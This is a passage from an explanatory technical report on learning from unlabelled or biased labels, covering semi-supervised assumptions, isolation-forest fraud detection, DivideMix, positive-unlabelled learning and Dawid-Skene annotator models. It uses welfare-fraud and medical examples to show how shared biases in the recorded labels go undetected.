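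That belief can do harm even when it sounds reasonable. Ben-David and colleagues built examples where each class forms a single hump, as the cluster assumption seems to require. When the humps are two bell curves of equal width that lie close together, they merge into one, and the best boundary runs through the densest point of the data. When one curve is twice as wide as the other, a boundary at the sparsest point between them makes about a quarter more errors than the best boundary, and in an extreme case it makes twice as many. A supervised learner would avoid these mistakes with a modest number of correct labels.

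Later work is more favorable to unlabeled data. *Unlabeled data* (2008) identifies large classes of problems in which semi-supervised learning clearly beats supervised learning. *Unlabeled Data Does Provably Help* (Darnstädt, Simon and Szörényi, 2013) disputes the belief that, without special assumptions, unlabeled data only marginally reduces the number of labels needed. The size of the reduction depends on the set of possible rules. *The Information-Theoretic Value of Unlabeled Data in Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019) examines rules that output the value of one of n yes-or-no features. For these rules, knowing the input distribution reduces the number of labels needed by a factor that grows with log n. If every rule is possible, knowing the distribution gives no reduction.

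### Causes and effects

Knowing how the data arose often makes it possible to judge in advance whether the inputs will reveal the outcome. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) argues that unlabelled inputs help when the outcome causes the features, but not when the features cause the outcome. With handwritten digits, for example, the digit a person intends to write causes the image. Each digit produces its own family of shapes, so the images form a mixture with one component per digit.

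Schölkopf and colleagues illustrate the opposite direction, predicting an effect from its cause, with a program that predicts how a cell will splice a genetic sequence. The splicing machinery works the same way whatever sequences it receives, so a catalogue of common sequences contains no information about how the cell splices them. In general, they assume that P(cause) and P(effect | cause) are independent, meaning that knowing one gives no information about the other. If x is the cause and Y* the effect, a better estimate of P(x) therefore cannot improve the estimate of P(Y* | x).

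The paper checks the prediction against others' published experiments but proves no theorems. In one set of 31 regression problems, the researchers judged that the target caused some of the features in seven and that the features caused the target in nine. Unlabelled data reduced the error in all seven and usually made little difference in the other nine. Two collections of classification problems showed a similar pattern, although only four of their datasets had features that caused the target. The researchers sorted the datasets by their own judgement, so some may be in the wrong group.

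*On the Role of Priors in Bayesian Causal Learning* (2025) finds in simulations that extra examples of the causes alone had no effect when the learner's starting assumptions treated the causes and the mechanism as unrelated. When those assumptions linked the two, the extra examples slowed learning.

Most practical datasets contain both causes and effects of the outcome. *Semi-Supervised Learning, Causality and the Conditional Cluster Assumption* (2019) shows that in this case the useful information is in how the effects are distributed among cases with the same causes. For example, if the test results of smokers of the same age form two clusters, those clusters may well separate people with lung disease from people without it. The share of smokers in the population does not help identify who has the disease.

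In welfare data, age, household size and earlier benefits mostly describe circumstances that existed before anyone made a false claim, so clustering on them will mainly group people by those circumstances. Bank transfers that contradict a declared income are traces of the false claim itself, so they are a better basis for finding it without labels.

### Anomaly detection for fraud

Fraud departments often use anomaly detection, which scores each case by how unusual it is, because it needs no labels. Tax authorities confirm fraud at only a small share of firms and miss many cases, according to *Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes and Multilayer Networks* (2026). But regions of the data still have to be named honest or suspect, and anomaly detection does this in advance by assuming that dense regions are honest and sparse ones suspect.

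Isolation forest, one of the best-known methods, relies on the fact that random cuts quickly separate an unusual case from the rest:

1. Take a random sample of cases, such as 256 insurance claims.
2. Pick a feature at random, such as the amount claimed, and a random value between its lowest and highest in the sample. Split the claims at that value.
3. Split each part again in the same way until every claim is alone or the tree reaches a depth limit. Count the splits it took to isolate each claim.
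4. Build many such trees and average the counts for each claim.

If five claims are for €900, €950, €1,000, €1,050 and €5,000, the first random cut on the amount isolates the €5,000 claim 96 percent of the time. The €1,000 claim always needs at least two cuts. *Semi-Supervised Supply Chain Fraud Detection with Unsupervised Pre-Filtering* (2025) gives the formula that turns the average count h(x) into a score:

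s(x) = 2^(−h(x)/c(n)), with c(n) = 2H(n − 1) − 2(n − 1)/n

Here n is the sample size, H(n − 1) is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1), and c(n) is the number of splits an average case would need. For 256 claims, c(n) is about 10.2. A claim that takes 10.2 splits scores 0.5, and one that takes only 4 splits scores 0.76. The user still has to decide which scores are high enough to investigate, because the unlabelled data does not determine that cut-off.

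*FRAUDGUESS* (2025) compares isolation forest with XGBoost, a supervised method, on a financial institution's transactions, only a few of which were labelled. In the table, average precision measures how well each method ranks fraud above other transactions.

| | Isolation forest | XGBoost | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features used | 5 | over 400 | none |
| Average precision | 21.4% | 24.2% | 0.2% |
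| Fraud among the top 100 | 85.6% | 71.0% | 0.1% |
| Fraud among the top 1,000 | 47.9% | 71.2% | 0.2% |

Isolation forest would have been the better choice for an institution that could investigate only 100 transactions, and XGBoost for one that could investigate 1,000. The researchers call the comparison unfair to isolation forest, which used only five features, far fewer than XGBoost. But they chose those five partly because the features worked on known types of fraud, so the unsupervised method benefited from the labels too. The comparison also can't measure how either method would do on fraud that nobody had recorded.

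A much larger comparison suggests that a few good labels are usually enough to beat unsupervised methods. In *Rethinking Weak Supervision in Anomaly Detection*, Yao, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested 36 methods, including isolation forest. On 47 tabular datasets, they labelled only some of the anomalies and left the rest unmarked in the training data, as undetected fraud is in an agency's files. Each method's score was the area under its precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking. The median unsupervised method scored 0.365. With 1 percent of the anomalies labelled, the supervised method XGBoost scored only 0.241, but CatBoost, also supervised, scored 0.521. With 10 percent labelled, XGBoost scored 0.622 and CatBoost 0.715.

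The number of labelled anomalies may matter more than their percentage of the data. In simulated factory data, *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (2026) finds that unsupervised methods perform best until about 20 to 50 labelled faults are available. An agency with thousands of past investigations probably has more positive labels than that, so a shortage of labels would be a poor reason for it to switch to unsupervised methods.

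Wrong or one-sided labels are a better reason to use unsupervised or semi-supervised learning. Yao and colleagues also flipped some training labels at random. Every method that used labels lost more accuracy when normal cases were labeled as anomalies than when anomalies were labeled as normal. In a fraud model's training data, a false accusation is therefore likely to do more damage than an overlooked case. The experiment doesn't cover systematic errors, such as officials mislabeling a whole group in the same way.

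In another test, Yao and colleagues labelled only some types of anomaly and then added other types to the test data. This is closer to what happens when investigators look for one kind of fraud. Methods designed for scarce labels did well on the known types, but their accuracy fell sharply as the share of new types grew. On photographs of metal nuts, one of these methods gave high scores to the defects it had seen but to almost none of the new ones. A method that modelled only normal nuts detected both kinds but raised many false alarms. General-purpose supervised methods such as CatBoost lost less accuracy than the specialised ones and stayed competitive even when new types dominated.

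### Why unusual need not mean fraudulent

People who commit fraud usually try to make their claims look ordinary. *Inductive inference of gradient-boosted decision trees on graphs for insurance fraud detection* (2025) states that "not all fraud cases are anomalies and not all anomalies are fraud". It adds that unsupervised methods often do worse than supervised ones on insurance and other financial fraud.

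Suppose 100 of 10,000 claims are fraudulent, and 40 of those look unusual. Suppose also that 3 percent of the 9,900 honest claims, or 297, look unusual because of a recent move abroad or a rare illness. If a detector flags every unusual claim, about one in eight of the flagged claims will be fraudulent, and the detector will miss 60 of the 100 frauds. A better measure of unusualness would not solve this, because the 297 honest claims really are unusual.

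Fraud can also be too common to stand out. If hundreds of claimants copy the same trick, their claims form a dense cluster, and isolation forest will give them low anomaly scores. But members of a small minority may get high scores only because few people resemble them.

### Choosing between clusterings

The same inputs usually support several clusterings. For example, welfare applications might fall into four equally large clumps: young people living alone, young people with families, older people living alone and older people with families. These clumps can be divided into two groups in seven ways, and either group can be the one flagged, so there are 14 possible rules for flagging some clumps and clearing the others. Splitting by age and splitting by household may produce equally tight and equally well-separated groups, in which case a measure of cluster quality cannot show which split,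 if either, is related to unlawful claims. Dan and colleagues make the same point about mixtures, noting that different sets of components can add up to exactly the same distribution of inputs.

Recorded labels could be used to choose between the clusterings, but they would bring back the officials' bias. If officials accuse young applicants more readily than older ones, the split by age will agree best with the records even if age has nothing to do with fraud. An auditor who clusters cases to look for unfair treatment has to make the same choice. Ben-David and colleagues object to one influential approach to semi-supervised learning because it offers no way to verify the assumed link between clusters and labels.

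Correct outcomes for a few cases can provide that check. If each of the four clumps contained only one kind of case, carefully investigating one application from each would identify the right rule. Reaching all four clumps would take about eight random draws on average. If the clumps are mixed, each needs enough investigated cases to show which outcome is more common.

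## Can a model learn its features without labels and use doubtful labels sparingly?

A developer with thousands of doubtful labels can still make limited use of them. One way is to learn features, the measurements on which a model bases its decisions, from the inputs alone, and use the labels only to fit a simple classifier to those features. Another is to keep the labels that look right and treat the remaining examples as unlabelled. Both methods work well when annotators' mistakes are scattered, but neither removes a mistake that annotators make consistently.

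### Learning features without labels

Contrastive learning, a form of self-supervised learning, produces features from unlabelled photographs in three steps:

1. Make two altered copies of every photograph in a batch, for example by cropping it, flipping it or changing its colours.
2. Pass each copy through a neural network that turns it into a list of numbers, its features.
3. Adjust the network so that two copies of the same photograph get similar features and copies of different photographs get dissimilar ones.

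For a copy i whose partner is copy j, training minimises

−log( exp(s_ij / t) / Σ exp(s_ik / t) ), summed over every other copy k in the batch

where s_ij is the similarity of the two lists of features and t is a constant. The fraction is the probability that the network gives to the true partner. A batch of 100 photographs offers 199 candidates, so guessing would give the partner a probability of about 0.5 percent. Colour and position differ between the copies, so the network has to rely on details that survive the changes, such as the shape of an ear. Photographs of two cats share many of these details. Their features therefore tend to be closer to each other than to those of a truck, even though nobody has labelled the cats.

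Zhu and colleagues propose learning features this way, or by any other method that needs no labels, and then leaving them fixed. The developer then trains a linear classifier on the features, treating all the recorded labels as correct. This classifier scores each class by a weighted sum of the features. Wrong labels can't damage the features, because the network that produces the features is never trained on labels.

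A linear classifier also has little room to memorise errors. With 768 features and two classes, it has 769 adjustable numbers, enough to reproduce almost any set of labels on 769 cases, but only about half of the possible sets on 1,538 cases and practically none of those on 50,000. A large network can bend its boundary around one cat mislabelled as a dog, but a linear classifier would have to move a boundary that also affects thousands of similar cats, and it would then match fewer of the recorded labels overall.

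This protection disappears when labels are scarce. If a city has 500 labelled applications and 768 features for each, even a linear classifier can usually fit every wrong label. To limit this, the developer can penalise large weights or use fewer features. *Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations* (2026) studies the second option by keeping only the directions along which the features vary most, then fitting the classifier to randomly corrupted labels.

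Zhu and colleagues chose the size of the penalty and the number of optimisation steps by trying different settings and keeping those that best predicted labels held out from training (cross-validation). The held-out labels were also noisy, so the method needs no clean data. This is reasonable when the errors are scattered, because a better rule still agrees with the noisy labels more often. If the labels were biased, cross-validation would select the settings that best reproduce the bias.

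In their experiments on CIFAR-10, the correctly labelled original of CIFAR-10N, a simple classifier resisted random label errors with all three kinds of input tested, but its accuracy depended on the features. A linear classifier on raw pixels was right 41 percent of the time when trained on correct labels and 39 percent when half the labels were wrong at random. On features from contrastive learning, the figures were 92 and 90 percent. The classifier mentioned earlier, which kept 99 percent accuracy in this test, used features from DINOv2, a large vision model that Meta trained on unlabelled images.

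### Treating suspect labels as missing

DivideMix, which Li, Socher and Hoi (2020), in *DivideMix*, introduced for image classification, tries to find the wrong labels during training. It relies on the tendency of networks to fit correct labels before wrong ones, and works as follows:

1. Train two networks on all the labels for a short warm-up, such as ten passes through the data.
2. Calculate each example's loss, −log(p), where p is the probability that the network gives to the recorded label. The loss is about 0.1 if p is 0.9 and about 4.6 if p is 0.01.
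3. Fit a mixture of two bell curves to the losses. For each example, let w be the probability that its loss belongs to the lower curve, and use w as the probability that its label is correct.
4. Keep the labels for which w is at least 0.5 and discard the others. Each network trains on the split that the other network produced.
5. Replace each kept label with w × label + (1 − w) × prediction. If w is 0.7 for a picture labelled "cat" and the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.2, the new label is 76 percent cat.
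6. Guess a label for each discarded one by averaging both networks' predictions on altered copies of the picture.
7. Push the refined and guessed labels closer to certainty. Then train on blends of two examples, with their pictures and labels mixed in the same proportions, and return to step 2 after each pass through the data.

The two networks exchange splits because a network that has already learned a wrong label would give it a low loss, keep it as clean and learn it more firmly. The networks start from different random weights, so they make somewhat different mistakes. When Li, Socher and Hoi swapped 40 percent of labels between similar classes, such as cats and dogs, DivideMix reached 93.4 percent accuracy with two networks and 91.9 percent with one. Without the label refinement in step 5, it reached 87.7 percent.

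DivideMix's gain over ordinary training was large when the label errors were random. With half of CIFAR-10's labels replaced by random ones, ordinary training peaked at 79 percent accuracy, then fell to 58 percent as the network memorised errors. DivideMix peaked at 95 percent and stayed near that level. The gain was smaller on Clothing1M, a dataset of a million shopping photographs with labels taken from the surrounding text, where accuracy rose from 69.2 to 74.8 percent.

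One part of DivideMix would need changing for fraud detection. To stop its networks from putting every example in the same class, it penalises them when their average predictions depart from equal class sizes. CIFAR's classes are equally large, but in Rotterdam only about 21 percent of a random sample of welfare recipients had a positive label. The penalty would push a model there towards flagging half of the recipients.

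### Results on human label errors

Simulated random errors don't reproduce the particular confusions people make, so CIFAR-10N and its 100-class counterpart, CIFAR-100N, use labels from human annotators. *Layer-Aware Influence for Online Data Valuation Estimation* (2025) explains that three people labelled each image through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. CIFAR-10N's "Aggregate" version, or "Aggre", takes the majority label. "Worst" uses a wrong label if any of the three annotators gave one, so it is useful as a stress test but would be a poor choice of training set for a real project.

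The table gives accuracy on correctly labelled test images. ProMix is a later method that, like DivideMix, selects labels that look clean. *XMix* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) builds on ProMix and uses DINOv2 to find each picture's ten nearest neighbours. When a picture's label already looks clean, XMix also keeps the labels of neighbours that share it. For pictures whose labels it discards, it guesses new labels from the predictions for their neighbours.

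| Method | CIFAR-10N "Aggre" | CIFAR-10N "Worst" | CIFAR-100N |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Share of training labels that are wrong* | *9.0%* | *40.2%* | *40.2%* |
| Linear classifier, DINOv2 features | 98.69% | 95.71% | 83.17% |
| Linear classifier, contrastive features from CIFAR images | 91.78% | 87.84% | 57.95% |
| DivideMix | 95.01% | 92.56% | 71.13% |
| ProMix | 97.65% | 96.34% | 73.79% |
| XMix | 97.7% | 96.4% | 74.2% |

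The linear classifier on DINOv2 features scores highest on "Aggre" and, by a wide margin, on CIFAR-100N, but ProMix and XMix beat it on "Worst". Zhu and colleagues also tried a sigmoid loss, which limits any one example's influence on training. It raised the "Worst" result to 96.66 percent, slightly above XMix's, but lowered the CIFAR-100N result to 82.03 percent. A developer without clean test labels wouldn't know which loss to choose.

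Much of this result is due to DINOv2, which learned from a very large collection of other images. DivideMix and ProMix learned only from CIFAR. When the linear classifier used features learned only from CIFAR images, it did worse than DivideMix in every column, and by 13 points on CIFAR-100N. Using this approach on welfare applications or court files therefore requires a good source of features for that kind of data, and there may be no equivalent of DINOv2.

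Recent work has not overturned the result on human errors. XMix improves on ProMix by 0.4 points or less in the table and remains nine points behind the linear classifier on CIFAR-100N, although it also has access to DINOv2 features. Its published comparison omits the linear classifier. XMix does much better than both other methods when nearly all labels are random. With about 85 percent of CIFAR-10's labels wrong, XMix reached 92.7 percent accuracy and ProMix reached 55.1 percent. The linear classifier reached 76.9 percent in a similar test by Zhu and colleagues.

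Even with the best features, human label errors lower accuracy more than random ones. With correct labels, the linear classifier on DINOv2 features reached 99.25 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10. Making 40 percent of the labels wrong at random lowered accuracy by 0.15 points, while the human "Worst" labels, with almost the same share of errors, lowered it by 3.5 points. On CIFAR-100N, human errors lowered accuracy by almost ten points.

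### Where the simple approach does worse

In *Beyond Small-Loss*, Li and Wang (2026) found that the linear classifier did poorly on medical images. They used DINOv2 features of 25,331 skin photographs covering eight diagnoses, and measured balanced accuracy, the share of cases a model recognises within each diagnosis, averaged across diagnoses. They corrupted labels either at random or by switching them to a similar diagnosis, such as from melanoma to an ordinary mole.

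| Method | Correct labels | 40% random errors | 40% switched to similar diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 62.2% | 40.9% | 48.1% |
| Small two-layer network | 68.4% | 45.4% | 53.6% |
| DivideMix | 62.1% | 49.7% | 52.1% |
| Early-learning regularisation | 63.4% | 55.6% | 53.3% |
| Prediction-agreement cascade | 66.0% | 51.9% | 56.7% |

Early-learning regularisation discourages a network from moving away from its early predictions. The cascade, which Li and Wang adapted from an earlier method, first trains a linear classifier and then trains a larger model only on the examples where the linear classifier agrees with the recorded label. Both methods did much better than the linear classifier alone under either kind of error.

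DINOv2's features separate skin diagnoses less well than everyday objects, so the linear classifier started from only 62 percent. The collection also has 12,875 images of ordinary moles but only 239 of dermatofibromas, which are harmless skin growths. If 40 percent of all labels switch at random to one of the other seven diagnoses, about 143 dermatofibromas keep their label while roughly 1,400 other images gain it. Nine in ten images labelled "dermatofibroma" then show something else. In CIFAR, all classes are the same size, so under the same random errors 60 percent of the images under each label are still correctly labelled.

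Co-Teaching, a method in which two networks each train only on examples that have a low loss in the other, also did badly on rare diagnoses. After 40 percent of labels had been switched to similar diagnoses, its overall accuracy was 68 percent, but it recognised no cases of three rare conditions, including squamous cell carcinoma, a skin cancer. The networks had seen few examples of these conditions and gave them high losses, so the method discarded correct labels along with wrong ones. On blood cell images, where the classes were closer in size, Co-Teaching kept a balanced accuracy of 94 percent.

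These errors were artificial, so the methods could rank differently on real misdiagnoses. But the results are a reason not to use the linear classifier everywhere just because it succeeded on CIFAR.

### Why consistent errors get through

DivideMix flags labels that have high losses because they are hard for the network to learn. If officials repeatedly make the same mistake about the same kind of person, the network learns the mistake easily, so the wrong labels have low losses and DivideMix can miss them.

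The earlier two-group example shows how badly this can go. In group B, officials recorded only 42 of the 60 real cases among every 100 people with the same description. After the warm-up, a network would give these people a probability of about 0.42 of being a case:

| Recorded label | Number of people | Wrong labels | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case | 42 | 0 | 0.87 |
| Not a case | 58 | 18 | 0.54 |

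If DivideMix separates the two losses, it discards the 42 "case" labels, all of which are correct, and keeps the 58 "not a case" labels. Wrong labels then make up 31 percent of those it keeps, up from 18 percent of the original 100. The networks then predict "not a case" for the people whose labels were discarded. Exchanging splits doesn't help, because both networks have learned from the same records. In practice the split would also depend on the losses of everyone else in the data, but the loss still wouldn't identify the 18 missed cases.

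Li, Socher and Hoi saw a milder form of this problem when they swapped labels between similar classes. During the warm-up, the network quickly fitted the wrong labels and became overconfident, and most losses fell close to zero. They added a penalty for confident predictions, which spread the losses out again. This worked because the correct label was still the most common one in each class. They tested noise levels only up to 40 percent because some classes become impossible to tell apart once more than half their labels are swapped.

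A more recent method finds many wrong labels that the loss no longer reveals. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained networks until the networks had fitted at least 99 percent of the wrong labels. For each example, the method calculates which network weights would change if training continued on the example's current label, and compares that pattern with the average for each class. It then repeats the calculation with the most similar other class as the label, and flags the example if the new label fits better.

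On the "Worst" labels, the method scored a wrong label as more suspicious than a correct one 94 to 96 percent of the time, compared with 73 to 76 percent for the loss. Removing the flagged examples and retraining raised accuracy by an average of 11.5 points across the image experiments. The method was much weaker on mistakes between similar classes. On CIFAR-100N, it found only 28 percent of the wrong labels that named a closely related class, compared with 54 percent of those that named an unrelated one.

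The class averages in this method also come from the recorded labels. If officials mislabel most people of a certain kind in the same way, those people become part of the wrong class's average. XMix's comparison of neighbours has a similar weakness. If two neighbouring cat photographs each have a 40 percent chance of a random wrong label, their labels agree only about 38 percent of the time, which is evidence of errors. If annotators call every cat of that breed a dog, the neighbours' labels always agree and the comparison misses the error.

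Learning features without labels doesn't solve this problem either, because the relative signal strength in group B is still zero. Better features could help only by separating the missed cases from everyone else, and even then every missed case would have the label "not a case" in the records.

### Human judgment in unlabelled data

Fixed features seem to limit the annotators' influence to the last step of training. Lao (2026), in *Position*, argues that unlabelled training still involves human supervision, because people choose the data and the training objective.

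A model trained on images without labels still inherits the choices of the people who took and selected them. Photographers usually centre one object and show it from a familiar angle. Lao's image search for "cup" returned many cups with the handle on the right. Developers then decide which pictures to collect and which to remove. DINOv2's developers, for example, gathered web images that resembled those in existing curated collections, including ImageNet, whose categories people had chosen and labelled.

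The training objective also adds assumptions. Contrastive learning treats two altered copies of a photograph as the same thing and different photographs as different things. That makes sense for a picture of one cat, but less so for a crowded street or a microscope slide with hundreds of cells. Even a simple change such as flipping the image requires judgment, because it is harmless for a cat but can change the meaning of a road sign.

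Lao argues that the data and objective have to match, citing a comparison of models from the DINO family, which includes DINOv2. Their accuracy on ImageNet rose as developers added training pictures centred on one object, but fell when they added more general scenes. This comparison probably exaggerates the problem, since ImageNet consists mostly of pictures centred on one object. A test on street scenes might have favoured the broader training data.

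One reply is that the distinction means little because every learning system depends on human choices. Lao accepts that assumptions are unavoidable and often useful, and adds that some come from geometry or motion instead of human preference. The proposed remedy is for researchers to report where their features came from, how people selected the training data, which changes the model learned to ignore, and whether anyone tuned the features on the evaluation data.

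Someone who trains a model without labels to avoid biased judgments replaces one set of judgments with another. If a welfare office's investigators distrust young applicants, features learned from applications in another city won't contain those investigators' decisions. But the features may reflect who applied there, which questions were on the forms and what earlier officials wrote in the files. They may also make it easy to identify a person's group, as text embeddings did in the admissions study by Isley and colleagues.

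Developers can sometimes reduce bias by choosing what the model should ignore. They could train it on pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name or nationality and require it to produce the same features for both. That would weaken the direct influence of those details, though an address or work history might still reveal the same information. The developers would also have to defend their judgment that those details should not matter.

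Lao also recommends testing a method with features from several differently trained models. If the results change sharply, they depend on how a particular model was developed. Similar results are weaker evidence that they don't, because many researchers use the same few families of models, which may share a bias. The test also can't detect bias in the recorded labels, since every version of the classifier learns from those labels.

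## Can the label errors be modelled instead of discarding the labels?

In the two-group example, officials found only 70 percent of the real cases in group B, so they recorded a rate of 42 percent. If the 70 percent figure is known, dividing 0.42 by 0.70 recovers the true rate of 60 percent without discarding any labels. Several methods work this way, treating the true outcome as hidden and modelling how the records arise from it. But the share of real cases found is usually unknown, so each method needs an assumption in its place.

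### When a "yes" is reliable but a "no" is not

Medical records list the diseases that doctors have found, so a patient with no diabetes diagnosis may be healthy or may never have been tested. Positive-unlabelled learning suits this kind of data because it treats positive records as correct and every other case as unlabelled (Bekker and Davis, 2018, *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*).

Let c(x) be the chance that a real case with description x gets a positive record. Positive records can come from real cases or from mistakes about other people:

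P(Y = 1 | x) = P(Y* = 1 | x) × c(x) + P(Y* = 0 | x) × P(Y = 1 | Y* = 0, x)

If nobody ever records a non-case as a case, the last factor is zero, which leaves

recorded rate = true rate × chance of being recorded

Suppose an agency records fraud for 10 percent of applicants in its northern district and 6 percent in its southern one. If investigators catch half of the fraud in the north and a quarter in the south, the true rates are 0.10 / 0.50 = 20 percent in the north and 0.06 / 0.25 = 24 percent in the south, so the south has the higher fraud rate despite its lower recorded rate.

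The simplest version of the method assumes that c is the same for every real case. Dividing by c then corrects the scores of a model trained on the raw records. The assumption also makes the recorded cases a random sample of all real cases, so the share of recorded cases that a model flags estimates its true positive rate. Positive predictive value is harder to estimate, because a flagged person without a positive record may still be a real case.

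The agency can't work out c from the records alone, since a low recorded rate can mean few real cases or poor detection. One way to estimate it is to find cases that are certainly positive. Suppose tax data prove that 200 applicants had undeclared jobs, and officials had recorded 100 of them as fraud. For those applicants c is 50 percent. The agency could apply that figure to everyone, but a job that appears in tax data is probably easier to discover than cash income. If so, 50 percent is too high for fraud in general, and the agency would underestimate the total amount of fraud.

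*Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Teisseyre, Furmańczyk and Mielniczuk, 2024) proposes a test of whether c is constant. The test treats the unrecorded people who look most likely to have a positive record as the missing cases, then checks whether the recorded cases resemble a random draw from the two groups combined. The user has to supply the overall true rate.

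Even with that rate, different situations can produce the same records. In the two-group example, the true rate was 60 percent in both groups, and the chances of a case being recorded were 95 and 70 percent. If the groups are equally large, officials who record 82.5 percent of cases in both would leave the same records when the true rates are 69 and 51 percent, which also average 60 percent. A test that receives only this data can't distinguish the two situations.

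### Estimating a ratio when the true rates are unknown

Hospitals correctly diagnose only about a quarter of intimate partner violence cases, and the share differs between racial groups. Shanmugam, Hou and Pierson (2024), in *Quantifying disparities in intimate partner violence*, estimate how much more common such violence is in one group than in another, without estimating how common it is in either. They make three assumptions:

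1. Every recorded case is a real case.
2. Within a group, every real case has the same chance of being recorded, whatever the patient's symptoms. The chance may differ between groups.
3. Patients with the same symptoms are equally likely to be victims, whichever group they belong to.

The recorded rate for group g with symptoms x is then P(Y* = 1 | x) × c_g, where c_g is the chance that a true case in that group is recorded.

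| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded violence among visits with facial injuries | 8% | 4% |
| Recorded violence among other visits | 2% | 1% |
| Share of visits with facial injuries | 10% | 30% |
| Recorded violence among all visits | 2.6% | 1.9% |

For the same symptoms, doctors record violence half as often in group B as in group A. Under the third assumption, this can only be because they miss more cases in group B. If they recorded the same share of cases in both groups, group B's overall recorded rate would be 3.8 percent, so violence is 3.8 / 2.6 = 1.46 times as common in group B, even though its actual recorded rate is lower. The true rates are still unknown. They are 5.2 percent in group A and 7.6 percent in group B if doctors record half of the cases in group A, and 10.4 and 15.2 percent if they record a quarter, but the ratio is the same.

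Shanmugam and colleagues applied the method to emergency department visits by adult women, using thousands of diagnosis codes as symptoms. One dataset came from a Boston-area hospital, and the other was a national sample of 15.4 million visits. In the national sample, violence was 2.44 times as common among patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes, as among other patients. It was 0.82 times as common among white patients as among non-white patients.

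The correction mattered most for income. The raw diagnoses showed no consistent trend, but the corrected estimates fell as neighbourhood income rose. Compared with all other patients, the ratio was 1.16 for the poorest quarter of neighbourhoods and 0.87 for the richest. This trend agrees with earlier research, which supports the method indirectly, but nobody knows the true rates among these patients.

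In simulations with known answers, the method stayed accurate while some existing methods gave ratios more than four times too high. The simulated patients in those comparisons satisfied all three assumptions, but real patients may not satisfy the third, as the researchers acknowledge. In the invented example, doctors might instead record cases equally well in both groups, while group A's patients are twice as likely to be victims as group B's patients with the same symptoms. The table would look the same, but violence would be 2.6 / 1.9 = 1.37 times as common in group A as in group B.

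Shanmugam and colleagues prove that, with this kind of violation, the method never overstates the ratio for the group with the higher true rate. They conclude that any group the method finds to be disproportionately affected really is. That conclusion fails in the example. The estimated ratio of group A to group B is 0.68, which is below the true 1.37, as the proof requires, but it wrongly implies that group B is worse affected.

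The researchers also suggest checking whether a less restricted model predicts the diagnoses better, and whether the predicted probabilities match the recorded rates in each group. The example passes both checks because the restricted model fits its records perfectly.

Fraud records may violate the first assumption, because investigators sometimes record fraud where there is none. Dividing by the probability that a fraud is recorded then magnifies those mistakes.

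### Agreement among several sources

When several people judge the same cases, their agreement contains information about how often each is wrong. Dawid and Skene (1979) used this in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* to estimate errors in patient records without knowing the true answers. Their method can run as follows:

1. Guess the true label of each case, for example by majority vote.
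2. Calculate each source's error rates against those guesses, separately for each class.
3. Recalculate the probability of each true label, giving more weight to sources with lower error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

The method assumes that the sources make mistakes independently of one another, given the true label. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls this assumption a simplification of reality that has still proved very useful.

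With three sources, a simple case needs no computer. Suppose three officials judge the same files with accuracies a₁, a₂ and a₃, and each is wrong equally often about real cases and non-cases. Two officials agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement₁₂ = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

Let b = 2a − 1, which is 0 for someone who flips a coin and 1 for someone who is always right. The formula then becomes 2 × agreement₁₂ − 1 = b₁b₂. If officials 1 and 2 agree on 74 percent of files, 1 and 3 on 66 percent, and 2 and 3 on 62 percent, then

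b₁b₂ = 0.48, b₁b₃ = 0.32, b₂b₃ = 0.24

b₁² = (0.48 × 0.32) / 0.24 = 0.64

So b₁ is 0.8, and dividing gives b₂ = 0.6 and b₃ = 0.4, which correspond to accuracies of 90, 80 and 70 percent. Accuracies of 10, 20 and 30 percent would produce the same agreement, so the user also has to assume that the officials are right more often than wrong.

In weak supervision, the sources are many crude rules written by developers, such as "suspicious if the declared rent exceeds the declared income". Each rule votes or abstains. *Snorkel* (2017) treats these rules as Dawid and Skene treated human observers, and *Fast and Three-rious* (2020) develops faster methods based on triplets of sources, like the calculation above. If the rules err independently and their average accuracy is above one half, the error of the combined vote falls exponentially as developers add rules. For 50 rules that never abstain and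 are right 70 percent of the time, *Snorkel* gives an upper limit on the error of exp(−2 × 50 × 0.2²), or about 2 percent.

### When the sources share a prejudice

Now suppose the three officials ignore the evidence and judge by the same stereotype, such as that young people with irregular work are cheating. The stereotype is right for 60 percent of files. The officials depart from it on 10, 20 and 30 percent of files respectively, independently of each other and of the truth. The three pairs of officials again agree on 74, 66 and 62 percent of files, so the method again gives accuracy estimates of 90, 80 and 70 percent.

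| | Official 1 | Official 2 | Official 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy inferred from agreement | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| Actual accuracy | 58% | 56% | 54% |

The method has measured how closely each official follows the stereotype. If half of all files are fraudulent and all three officials call one fraudulent, the inferred probability that they are right is about 99 percent, but the actual probability is 60 percent. Adding officials with the same stereotype would push the inferred probability closer to 100 percent, while the actual probability could not rise above 60 percent.

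An auditor who compared groups could miss a stereotype that the officials share. If the officials judged group A on the evidence and group B by the stereotype, with the same amount of individual variation, their agreement and inferred accuracies would be equally high in both groups.

Three sources leave little room to check the model. Their yes-or-no answers can form eight patterns, whose frequencies give seven independent numbers. If error rates can differ between real cases and non-cases, there are also seven unknowns: two error rates for each source and the share of real cases. A fourth source gives fifteen numbers for nine unknowns, which might reveal that two of the sources copy each other. It wouldn't reveal a stereotype that all four share. Their answers are independent once you know whether an example fits the stereotype, so the model fits perfectly but estimates which examples fit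 the stereotype instead of which are real cases.

Errors can also be linked without prejudice, because some files are harder than others. If all the officials are right about the easy half of the files and each is right about 60 percent of the hard half, each is 80 percent accurate overall. Any two officials agree on 76 percent of files, and from this the method gives an accuracy estimate of 86 percent.

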